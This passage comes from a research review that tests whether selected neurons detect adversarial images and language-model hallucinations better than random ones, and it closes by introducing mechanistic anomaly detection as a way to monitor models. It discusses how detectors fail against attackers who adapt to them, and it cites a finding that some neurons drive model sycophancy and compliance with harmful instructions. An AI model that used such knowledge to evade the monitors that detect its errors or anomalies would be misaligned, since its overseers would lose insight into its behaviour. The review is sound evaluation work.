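where d(k, m) is the length of the shortest path between nodes k and m. The paper sets the length of a connection equal to its relevance, which has an odd effect. A neighbour across a connection with relevance 1 adds 1/2 to the sum, while a neighbour across a connection with relevance 3 adds only 1/8, so more relevant connections make nodes count as further apart. The third statistic, outermost edge relevance, is the list of relevances between the last two layers, with a zero for every connection that the filter removed.

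A logistic regression then classifies images from one statistic at a time. In most cases, the researchers trained it on about 14,000 images and tested it on about 6,000. For the three large networks, they saved time by computing the graph only for the last three layers, which leaves out all the convolutional layers.

The table shows some of the results, with specificity first and sensitivity second, both in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the attacks are standard in the research literature.

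| Network and images | Attack | Degree | Node importance | Outermost edge relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 100 / 99.93 | 100 / 99.94 | 100 / 99.88 |
| VGG19, SVHN | DeepFool | 98.80 / 99.18 | 99.34 / 99.39 | 99.96 / 98.37 |
| VGG19, SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 97.67 / 29.68 | 98.84 / 9.68 | 100 / 0 |
| Small network, MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 99.00 / 95.45 | 84.80 / 24.54 | 100 / 0 |
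| Small network, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 98.05 / 99.19 | 52.75 / 62.37 | 100 / 0 |
| Small network, MNIST | Square | 99.86 / 65.44 | 97.71 / 5.53 | 100 / 0 |

On VGG19, all three statistics work almost perfectly against two of these attacks but fail against Carlini–Wagner, which researchers consider one of the hardest attacks to detect. Degree catches 29.68% of the Carlini–Wagner images. With outermost edge relevance, the detector labels every image normal and so catches none.

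The filter had not removed all the evidence, however. Nwaigwe and colleagues also applied a second test to the same degrees. For each selected node j, it compares the node's degree zⱼ in the new image with its degrees in known normal and adversarial images that the network put in the same class:

$$\mathrm{WSR}=\frac{\sum_j \operatorname{mean}\,|z_j-\text{normal degrees}|}{\sum_j \operatorname{mean}\,|z_j-\text{adversarial degrees}|}$$

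Suppose a node has degree 5 in the new image, 6, 6 and 4 in three normal images, and 1, 2 and 3 in three adversarial ones. The average distance is 1 to the normal images and 3 to the adversarial ones, so the ratio is 1/3 and the image looks normal. The detector raises an alarm when the ratio is above some threshold.

For VGG19 on SVHN under the Carlini–Wagner attack, this test reached an AUROC of 0.946 when it chose nodes separately for each predicted class. Restricting it to nodes whose average degree was higher for normal images in every class left 63 nodes and lowered the AUROC to 0.763. The logistic regression used the same filter, so the filter alone can't explain its weak results. Part of the improvement may come from the change of measure, since AUROC covers all cut-offs and the logistic regression's sensitivity depends on one. The second test also did worse than guessing on another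 small MNIST network, with an AUROC of about 0.4 under the same attack.

The zeros for MNIST have a different cause. Outermost edge relevance detected no adversarial images under any of the six attacks, because the largest relevances were nearer the input and the 1% threshold set every connection between the last two layers to zero. Normal and adversarial images then had identical lists of zeros, so no classifier or cut-off could have separated them. Degree, computed from the remaining connections elsewhere in the network, still detected at least 95% of adversarial images under five of the attacks.

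The alpha-beta rule may have helped push the top scores towards the input. The paper gives α as 10⁻⁷ and the stabiliser as 2, but these values appear to be swapped. If α was 2, a node passes back positive scores totalling twice its relevance and negative scores that offset the excess. The negative scores don't lower the positive ones in a ranking by signed score, so the largest positive scores can grow from layer to layer on the way back.

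An older detector, from Gebhart and Schrater's *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017), avoided the problem by setting a separate threshold for each layer. It also kept the top 1% of connections, but ranked them by the absolute value of weight times activation. The thresholds were separate because typical values differed greatly between layers and were generally higher in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. The detector compares the parts of the graph that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds, and it classified MNIST images as normal or adversarial with 98% accuracy.

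Nwaigwe and colleagues did not run their classifiers on a random 1% of connections or on the plain activations of the same layers, so their results don't show how much LRP contributed. They compared the second test with random subspace analysis, which checks a layer's activations against the average for each class. They write that both versions of their test outperform it, which is true in most cases. But on InceptionResNetV2, a larger image network, with CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), random subspace analysis had an AUROC of 0.99 under both Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, while the better version of their test had 0.96 and 0.89.

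A later method, CIGA, which Fei Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses LRP to find the important nodes for normal images and learns only what normal looks like, so it needs no attack examples. Ben Hmida and Khan's *NeuroTrace* (2026) selects nodes whose activations pass a threshold instead of using LRP, partly to avoid depending on a single attribution filter. Against projected gradient descent, a common attack, they report detection rates of 99.75% for NeuroTrace and 90.09% for CIGA.

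The comparison between the two filters is uneven because NeuroTrace was trained on adversarial images and CIGA wasn't. When Ben Hmida and Khan trained NeuroTrace only on black-box attacks, which don't use the network's internal workings, it detected 93.33% of the images from projected gradient descent, much closer to CIGA's figure. Their attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which they call relatively strong, and such changes may be easier to detect than subtle ones. Extracting one graph from a small image network took 16 to 21 seconds.

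### A few dozen units per class

A detector that watches a fixed set of nodes doesn't need a new attribution for every image. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve…*, chose such a set by sparse regression. They recorded the strength of every unit's response to the training images, where a unit is a neuron or a convolutional channel, and solved

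$$\min_W \lVert X^\top W-L^\top\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w_c\rVert_1\le\mu \ \text{ for every class } c$$

X contains the responses, L contains the images' class labels, and w_c contains the weights for class c. The limit μ on the sum of absolute weights forces most of the weights to zero, and the units with non-zero weights count as relevant to the class.

"Relevant" has a different meaning here than in LRP. The regression selects units that help predict the label, whether or not they influence the network's output.

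Granda and colleagues ran the selection twice for each class, once on normal images and once on adversarial images that the network had mistaken for that class. They kept the units selected both times, which came to 20 to 40 per class in DenseNet, a convolutional network with 3,272 units. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then classified images from these units' activations. One version received only the activations for the predicted class, with zeros for the rest, and the other received the activations for all classes.

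The test set contained 10,000 normal and 10,000 adversarial images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. These results are for CIFAR-10 at the strictest limit, μ = 10. JSMA is a third standard attack.

| Units | Input to the classifier | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Predicted class only | 0.954 | 0.926 | 0.879 |
| On only one list | Predicted class only | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.873 |
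| On both lists | All classes | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.721 |
| On only one list | All classes | 0.860 | 0.932 | 0.880 |

A small share of the network carries enough information to detect these attacks fairly well. But the results give little support to the theory behind the selection, that attacks work through the units relevant in both conditions. When the classifier received the units for all classes, it detected Carlini–Wagner attacks much better from units on only one list than from units on both (0.880 against 0.721). There may have been more units on only one list, which could explain some of the difference.

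Granda and colleagues tested random units only in a preliminary check, which measured how far each image's activations lay from the average for a class. With the selected units, adversarial images lay close to the class they were mistaken for. With random units, the distances did not separate normal from adversarial images, or one class from another. The researchers never trained the detector on random units, so there is no accuracy to compare with 0.954 or 0.879. A random forest can combine many weak signals that a single distance does not show, so random units might detect attacks better than the check suggests.

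The closest thing to a full-network control is NIC, a detector that uses all the neurons. On 100 CIFAR-10 images per attack, Granda and colleagues' detector scored 0.940, 0.951 and 0.820 with μ = 20, while NIC's published results were 1.00, 0.96 and 0.94. NIC also uses many classifiers and a different training set, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selecting nodes, but it gives no sign that leaving out most of the network improves detection. The smaller detector also wrongly flagged about 14% of normal images in the Carlini–Wagner test.

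### Witness neurons and a disputed result

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, the detector with the most thorough re-evaluations. AmI protects face-recognition networks. It is based on the idea that a correct identification should depend on features people can recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and that an identification that depends on something else is suspect.

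To find the neurons for noses, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed by more than their layer's median. They then copied the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. Neurons that met both conditions in a majority vote over ten images became "witnesses". No layer had more than 19 witnesses for any one feature, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons per layer.

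AmI runs each new photograph through the original network and a copy in which the witnesses' activations are stronger and many other activations are weaker. If the two networks predict different identities, AmI flags the photograph as adversarial.

Tao and colleagues reported that their detector caught 94% of adversarial images across seven kinds of attack and falsely flagged 9.91% of normal ones. Feature squeezing, which simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes, caught 55% and falsely flagged 23.3%. Leaving out the witnesses for one facial feature hardly changed the detection rate, which Tao and colleagues took as a sign of robustness, but it raised the false alarm rate to between 18% and 27%.

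The paper reports no test with random witnesses. Such a test would matter because an adversarial image's label may be fragile, changing under many kinds of disturbance to the image or inside the network. Feature squeezing relies on something similar. If labels are this fragile, strengthening any small group of neurons might expose some attacks, even if those neurons have nothing to do with noses.

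The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is one word, "No." The detection rate fell to 0% on untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. AmI would therefore flag normal photographs more often than these adversarial ones. Carlini also noted that Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change the image, so it was unclear what they were claiming.

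In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected to how Carlini measured detection. Carlini's evaluation counted only images to which both networks gave the same wrong label. AmI misses every such image by definition, so a detection rate calculated from these images alone has to be zero.

The objection is right about the percentage, but the security problem remains. Carlini asked whether an attacker can produce an image that AmI misses, while Ma and colleagues asked what share of a batch AmI would flag. A detector can flag most of a batch and still miss an image that an attacker keeps adjusting until it gets through. That failure matters more than the share flagged if a single undetected image is enough to unlock a door.

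Ma and colleagues also failed to reproduce AmI's own results at the published settings. The decisive setting was β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. In the published code, AmI multiplies a witness's activation by

$$2.15-e^{-x/\beta}$$

where x is the distance of the activation from a minimum value, in standard deviations. With x = 3, the factor is 1.20 at the default β of 60, 1.46 at β = 8 and 1.60 at β = 5, so a lower β makes the second network differ more from the first. Matching the published detection rates took a different β for almost every attack.

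| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, next label as target | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first label as target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next label as target | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

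Someone running AmI would have to know which attack to expect before choosing β, and Tao and colleagues gave no procedure for choosing it.

With β at 5, AmI flagged all four images it had missed in Ma and colleagues' repetition of Carlini's test. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) gives a fuller count. At the same setting, AmI flagged all 1,320 altered images that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that had not. About 20% of all the altered images had fooled the network, compared with 21% of those AmI flagged, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether an image had fooled the network.

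At the default setting, AmI caught 10 of the 13 images that had fooled the network and flagged only 10 of the 4,251 that had not. This looks far better, but 13 images are too few for a reliable detection rate. The two runs must also have covered different images, because changing β affects only the second network, yet the number of images that fooled the first went from 13 of 4,264 to 1,320 of 6,705. Neither run measures false alarms on ordinary photographs, because the images that failed to fool the network had also been altered.

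Ma and Ye found that the results also depended on the operating system and the software library, although their samples contained only a few images. Neither re-evaluation found a setting that reproduced AmI's published rates across attacks, so the 94% figure is not good evidence of how AmI would perform in practice.

### Attributions that shift while the prediction stays

A detector that computes a new attribution for each image is also vulnerable to small changes in the image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) summarises earlier findings that changes too small to see can dramatically alter an attribution map without changing the network's top label.

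The function y = max(x₁, x₂) shows why this can happen. At (1.00, 0.99), gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. At (0.99, 1.00), the scores are 0 and 1. The output is 1.00 both times and each input changes by only 0.01, but a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring node would switch from x₁ to x₂. ReLU networks contain many such switching points.

A detector like that of Nwaigwe and colleagues uses the surviving connections to identify adversarial images. If an attacker can shift those connections, an adversarial image might produce a normal-looking graph, or a harmless image might raise an alarm. The findings concern maps of pixel scores, so they don't establish how easily a graph of internal connections would shift. AmI and the detector of Granda and colleagues are less exposed because their nodes are chosen in advance, so an attacker can change the activations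 of those nodes but not which nodes are used.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this fragility by constructing attribution maps that are guaranteed to stay the same under any change below a certain size, and applies this to 12 attribution methods. The guarantee covers maps of the input, not selections of internal nodes. *PASA* (2024) instead uses the fragility for detection, flagging images according to how strongly their predictions and attributions react to added noise.

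### Untested claims of resistance

Nwaigwe and colleagues argue that an attack against their detector would be very difficult to design, because keeping the top 1% of connections is not a differentiable operation. They didn't run such an attack. The lack of useful gradients may make undetected images harder to search for, but it doesn't mean that such images are rare. In their own results, about 70% of the Carlini–Wagner adversarial images passed the degree test on VGG19, although nobody had designed them to.

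Gebhart and Schrater also expected their detector to work whatever algorithm produced the adversarial images, but they tested only one. Granda and colleagues, and Ben Hmida and Khan, don't claim that their methods resist attacks aimed at the detector, and they list such attacks as future work.

Tests on a fixed set of attacks measure how well a detector recognises images made without it in mind. A real attacker can choose an attack after learning about the detector, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *GraphRectify* that earlier detectors that looked reliable in ordinary tests have often failed against such attackers. They tested their own detector on three sets of images against four attacks aimed jointly at the classifier and the detector. GraphRectify learns from relationships between summaries of several layers and doesn't select nodes by attribution, so its results don't show whether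 an LRP filter would resist such attacks. They do show that researchers can test a graph-based detector this way, and a claim of resistance has little support without such a test.

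## Do selected neurons detect hallucinations better than random ones?

Selected neurons detect hallucinations better than random ones when a detector uses only a few dozen neurons. With a few hundred, random neurons do almost as well, and with several thousand they can do slightly better. The first large study of hallucination neurons made selection look more important than it is, partly because it compared only very small sets.

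### Fewer than one neuron in a thousand

Gao and colleagues asked six language models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated each answer. The sparse logistic regression on the neurons' CETT scores kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand, or about 160 neurons in Mistral-7B, 35 in Gemma-3-4B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

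For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. They tested both kinds of classifier on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy with selected neurons, then with random ones.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
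|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

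Selected neurons beat random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and on real questions they lead by 7 to 20 percentage points. The one exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where selected neurons score 43.1% and random ones score 50.6%. The researchers chose the neurons using trivia questions that all have true answers, so the neurons might respond to failed recall but not to pure invention. However, that wouldn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B is different, because the same procedure worked on invented entities in the other five models.

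Most later studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. Accuracies of 78.4% and 61.7% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.66 if each class's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread and the cut-off is optimal. But the cut-off may not have been optimal. Only a quarter of the training examples were positive, because words outside the answer also counted as negative, while hallucinations made up half of the test answers to real questions. A weak detector trained this way may label too many answers as correct, and its accuracy then understates how well it ranks hallucinations above correct answers.

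### Transfer to other subjects

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight and 0.63 on NQ-Open with four. The paper compares these detectors with guessing, not with detectors that use random neurons. Its results therefore confirm that a few neurons can be enough to detect hallucinations, but don't show whether the selected neurons work better than random ones.

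A detector trained on TriviaQA also reached 0.87 on BioASQ, but one trained on BioASQ reached only 0.63 on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of short factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) tested transfer between less similar material. It trained a detector on each of six subjects and tested each detector on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC, with the training subject on the left.

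| | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
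| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The detectors' average AUROC is 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. They transfer reasonably well only between law and science. Some results are far below chance (0.5). In Nemotron-4B, for example, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. The paper takes this as a sign that neurons which predict errors in one subject predict correct answers in another.

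A simpler possibility is that the detector learns which label is usually wrong in its training data. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of short phrases, and the code task is to spot vulnerabilities, so a "hallucination" here is often just a wrong label. If a model's mistakes are mostly wrong "yes" answers in one dataset and wrong "no" answers in another, a detector trained on the first may learn to flag "yes", and its AUROC on the second would be below 0.5. Some of the test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 answers.

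The experiment tested each classifier on the new subject without retraining its weights. Retraining might have helped, so the result doesn't show that the neurons themselves are useless there. Poor transfer also isn't limited to small sets of selected neurons. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used whole hidden states, the lists of about 4,000 numbers that pass from layer to layer. For each dataset, it computed the direction from the average hidden state for correct answers to the average for hallucinated ones. These directions were almost at right angles between datasets, with a cosine of about 0.12, so a detector that reads the whole hidden state would also need retraining for a new dataset.

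### A few hundred random neurons

Vankadaru and colleagues tested random sets of neurons large enough that they might match selected ones. They gave about 21,000 medical questions to each of four models, three of them specialised in medicine, and recorded neurons in the layer where detection worked best.

The table shows the AUROC of the paper's best probe, of 500 random neurons and of the full layer. The last column shows the AUROC a detector would achieve if it ranked questions only by the error rate of the dataset they came from, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers in its four datasets.

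| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Full layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Probes on the random neurons scored within 0.007 of the best probe in every model and beat the full layer each time. Selected neurons did clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two scored the same at around 300.

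The last column weakens this evidence for two of the models. Error rates vary widely between datasets. Meditron got 74% of the questions from medical licensing exams wrong, but only 5% of the automatically generated questions about research abstracts. The datasets' formats also differ, so a detector using almost any few hundred neurons can probably distinguish them. In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, distinguishing the datasets would by itself explain nearly all of the detectors' success. Detectors trained and tested on a single set of exam questions reached only 0.58 to 0.61 in these two models. Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence that random neurons carry information about errors themselves, because its 0.859 is far above 0.67.

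*NeuroActiSep* is designed to avoid the problem. It selects neurons using 4,000 pairs of answers, one correct and one hallucinated, to questions of the same type, such as where someone was born. It ranks neurons from all layers by the difference between their average contributions in correct and hallucinated answers. The paper then compares the top few thousand neurons with 50 random sets of the same size and with the lowest-ranked neurons.

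| Neurons or activations read | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random sets of neurons, which include many low-ranked ones, detect hallucinations slightly better than the top-ranked neurons do. The ranking is still clearly informative, since the lowest-ranked neurons are almost useless for detection.

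The results differ for small sets. *NeuroActiSep* also compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected ones, to rule out a good choice of layer as the explanation. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they were ahead in Mistral with up to 64 neurons and slightly ahead in Llama with up to 128, but never ahead in Qwen.

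The number of neurons therefore explains much of the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues' results. Nine and 35 neurons are both in the range where selection also helps in the later studies. The number of neurons is a weaker explanation for Mistral-7B, because 160 random neurons should already do fairly well. The choice of cut-off and the smaller number of training examples may have worsened the random detector's performance for that model.

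### Why random sets catch up

Random neurons catch up with selected ones because many neurons carry weak versions of the same signal. Suppose a detector reads k neurons. Each neuron's average activation differs between hallucinated and correct answers by d within-class standard deviations. Within each class, any two neurons have correlation r.

The detector adds up the nodes. The class averages of the sum differ by kd, and its variance within a class is k + k(k − 1)r. The squared separation of the sum is therefore

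$$D^2=\frac{(kd)^2}{k+k(k-1)r}=\frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Because the nodes are all alike, no other weighting does better. If the sums follow normal distributions, the difference between a random hallucinated case and a random correct one has mean D and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

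With d = 0.2 and r = 0.02, a single node has an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Ten nodes give D² = 0.4/1.18 = 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.66. The AUROC is 0.79 with 100 nodes and 0.82 with 300. As k grows further, D² approaches d²/r = 2, so the AUROC can't rise above 0.84. If the nodes were uncorrelated, 300 of them would reach 0.99, so even a correlation of 0.02 makes most of the later nodes redundant.

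Selected nodes have a larger separation d, but usually also a larger correlation r. Suppose every node is a noisy copy of one shared signal. A node that follows the signal twice as closely has twice the separation, and two such nodes have four times the correlation. Selected nodes with d = 0.4 and r = 0.08 therefore have the same limit as the random nodes. If the selected nodes also share some noise, for example because they come from the same few layers, r may be 0.1, which lowers the limit.

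| Nodes | Random: d = 0.2, r = 0.02 | Selected: d = 0.4, r = 0.08 | Selected, some shared noise: d = 0.4, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

With 10 nodes, selecting them rather than picking them at random raises the detector's score by 0.08 or 0.09. With 300, selection raises the score by 0.01 in one case and lowers it by 0.01 in the other. The 300-node result is similar to that in *NeuroActiSep*, where most of the top-ranked neurons came from the upper layers.

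The numbers are invented, and real neurons are not equally informative, but several findings support the idea of a shared signal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. Vankadaru and colleagues found that a single direction, the one along which a layer's activations vary most, had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, which in the three medical models was at most 0.04 below the best probe.

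Lee and colleagues found something similar in hidden states. The direction between the two class averages had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a classifier that used all the entries. A hundred random entries reached 0.840, and 200 selected ones recovered 98.3% of the full classifier's AUROC. Because these sets differ in size, the comparison doesn't show how much selection contributed. The answers also came with the datasets and were not written by the models. In a small pilot with model-written answers, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing.

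According to the formula, an extra node never hurts, but a real classifier can overfit when it reads many nodes. In Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, AUROC peaked at about 300 to 750 neurons and then fell. A stronger penalty on large weights can reduce overfitting. When Lee and colleagues made the penalty a thousand times stronger, the AUROC of classifiers that read a whole hidden state rose from 0.935 to 0.957. The full layer may therefore have lost to 500 random neurons partly because leaving neurons out made up for a penalty that was too weak.

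### Changing the neurons instead of reading them

If a few neurons caused hallucinations, reducing their activations should make a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues multiplied their selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise, following misleading information in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions.

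Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubting user rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one form. They warn that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons is not enough for effective control. They don't report what happens when random neurons are scaled in the same way.

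Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether steering makes answers more correct. They changed activations in one layer in three ways: at the neurons with the highest CETT, along the direction of greatest variation, and along the direction between the averages for hallucinated and correct answers. Changing selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. Stronger steering didn't help, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting an advantage because they included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

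*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports similarly small effects. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1 points. Neither change was significant.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that suppressing nine neurons in Gemma-3-4B significantly lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as much. The paper presents the drop as evidence that the selected neurons help cause hallucinations, but if they did, suppressing them should have raised accuracy.

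Redundancy is one reason a readable signal may be hard to change. If thousands of neurons carry a copy of it, a detector needs only a few hundred, but silencing nine leaves the rest in place. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because Vankadaru and colleagues also steered along directions that involve the whole layer. The signal may instead be a by-product of uncertainty that later layers don't use, though results on this conflict. Lee and colleagues found that removing the direction between the class averages from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, while reinforcing it made the model less truthful.

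The choice of test probably matters just as much. A model can comply less by questioning a premise or refusing a request, without learning anything new. Steering might make a model more willing to say "I don't know", but it can't supply a missing fact. The medical questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so admitting ignorance could not improve a model's result.

### Truth neurons

The neurons in these experiments predicted errors well, although nobody had chosen them for their influence on the answer. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) selected neurons for that influence. They gave six models questions from TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B. They used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the true answer, then subtracted its contribution to the probability of the false one.

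They kept neurons that scored among the highest on at least 40% of the questions. They selected neurons on half of the questions and ran their significance tests on the other half, to avoid rewarding neurons that had scored well by luck. They then set the selected neurons to zero, and did the same with an equal number of random ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question.

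| Model | Neurons selected | TruthfulQA, unchanged | Random neurons at zero | Selected neurons at zero | MMLU, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 / 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 / 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 / 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 / 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 / 44.7 |
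| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 / 55.7 |

Intervening on 37 selected neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19 percentage points, while intervening on random neurons made almost no difference. Choosing nodes by how much they contribute to the output therefore finds nodes that the output depends on.

It is less clear that these neurons are specific to truthfulness. With the neurons suppressed, four of the models scored within one point of the 50% expected from guessing on TruthfulQA. The neurons might help a model choose between options A and B in general. OLMo-2-7B fits this explanation because it lost only 1.4 points on TruthfulQA but fell almost to guessing on MMLU. Mistral-Nemo doesn't fit it, because its MMLU result hardly changed. Li and colleagues also tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, partly because stricter thresholds left too few neurons for suppression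 to have much effect.

They didn't build a detector from these neurons, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the neurons would flag a false answer. It also only made the models worse. Damaging a mechanism is much easier than improving it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that turning the same neurons up would make a model more truthful.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* comes closest to showing an improvement. It studies references invented by Qwen2.5-32B and selects separate sets of 30 to 224 neurons for errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the identifiers of published documents). The table shows the percentage of references with a correct entry in each field before any change, after the researchers set that field's neurons to zero, and after they set random neurons to zero.

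| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Detection improved by about six points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs, and got worse for years and venues. The selected neurons did better than the random ones in four of the five fields, with a p-value of 0.062.

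Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references. Surprisingly, silencing at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16 points, while random neurons had no measurable effect in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. If small, arbitrary disturbances can change this model's references that much, the six-point gain could come from a disturbance that happened to help. Repeating the test on several thousand references would show whether the gain is real.

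## Do attribution scores detect anomalies better than activations?

A detector can take attribution scores as input instead of using them to choose which nodes to watch. In the most direct comparison, detectors given attribution scores did slightly worse on average than detectors given activations, but caught some anomalies that the latter missed.

The comparison comes from research on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even when the outputs look normal. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, proposed this approach in 2022. The detector learns what the model's internal values look like on examples where people trust its behaviour, then flags new cases that differ. Nobody has to understand those values or know what kind of anomaly to expect.

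### Models with two ways of answering

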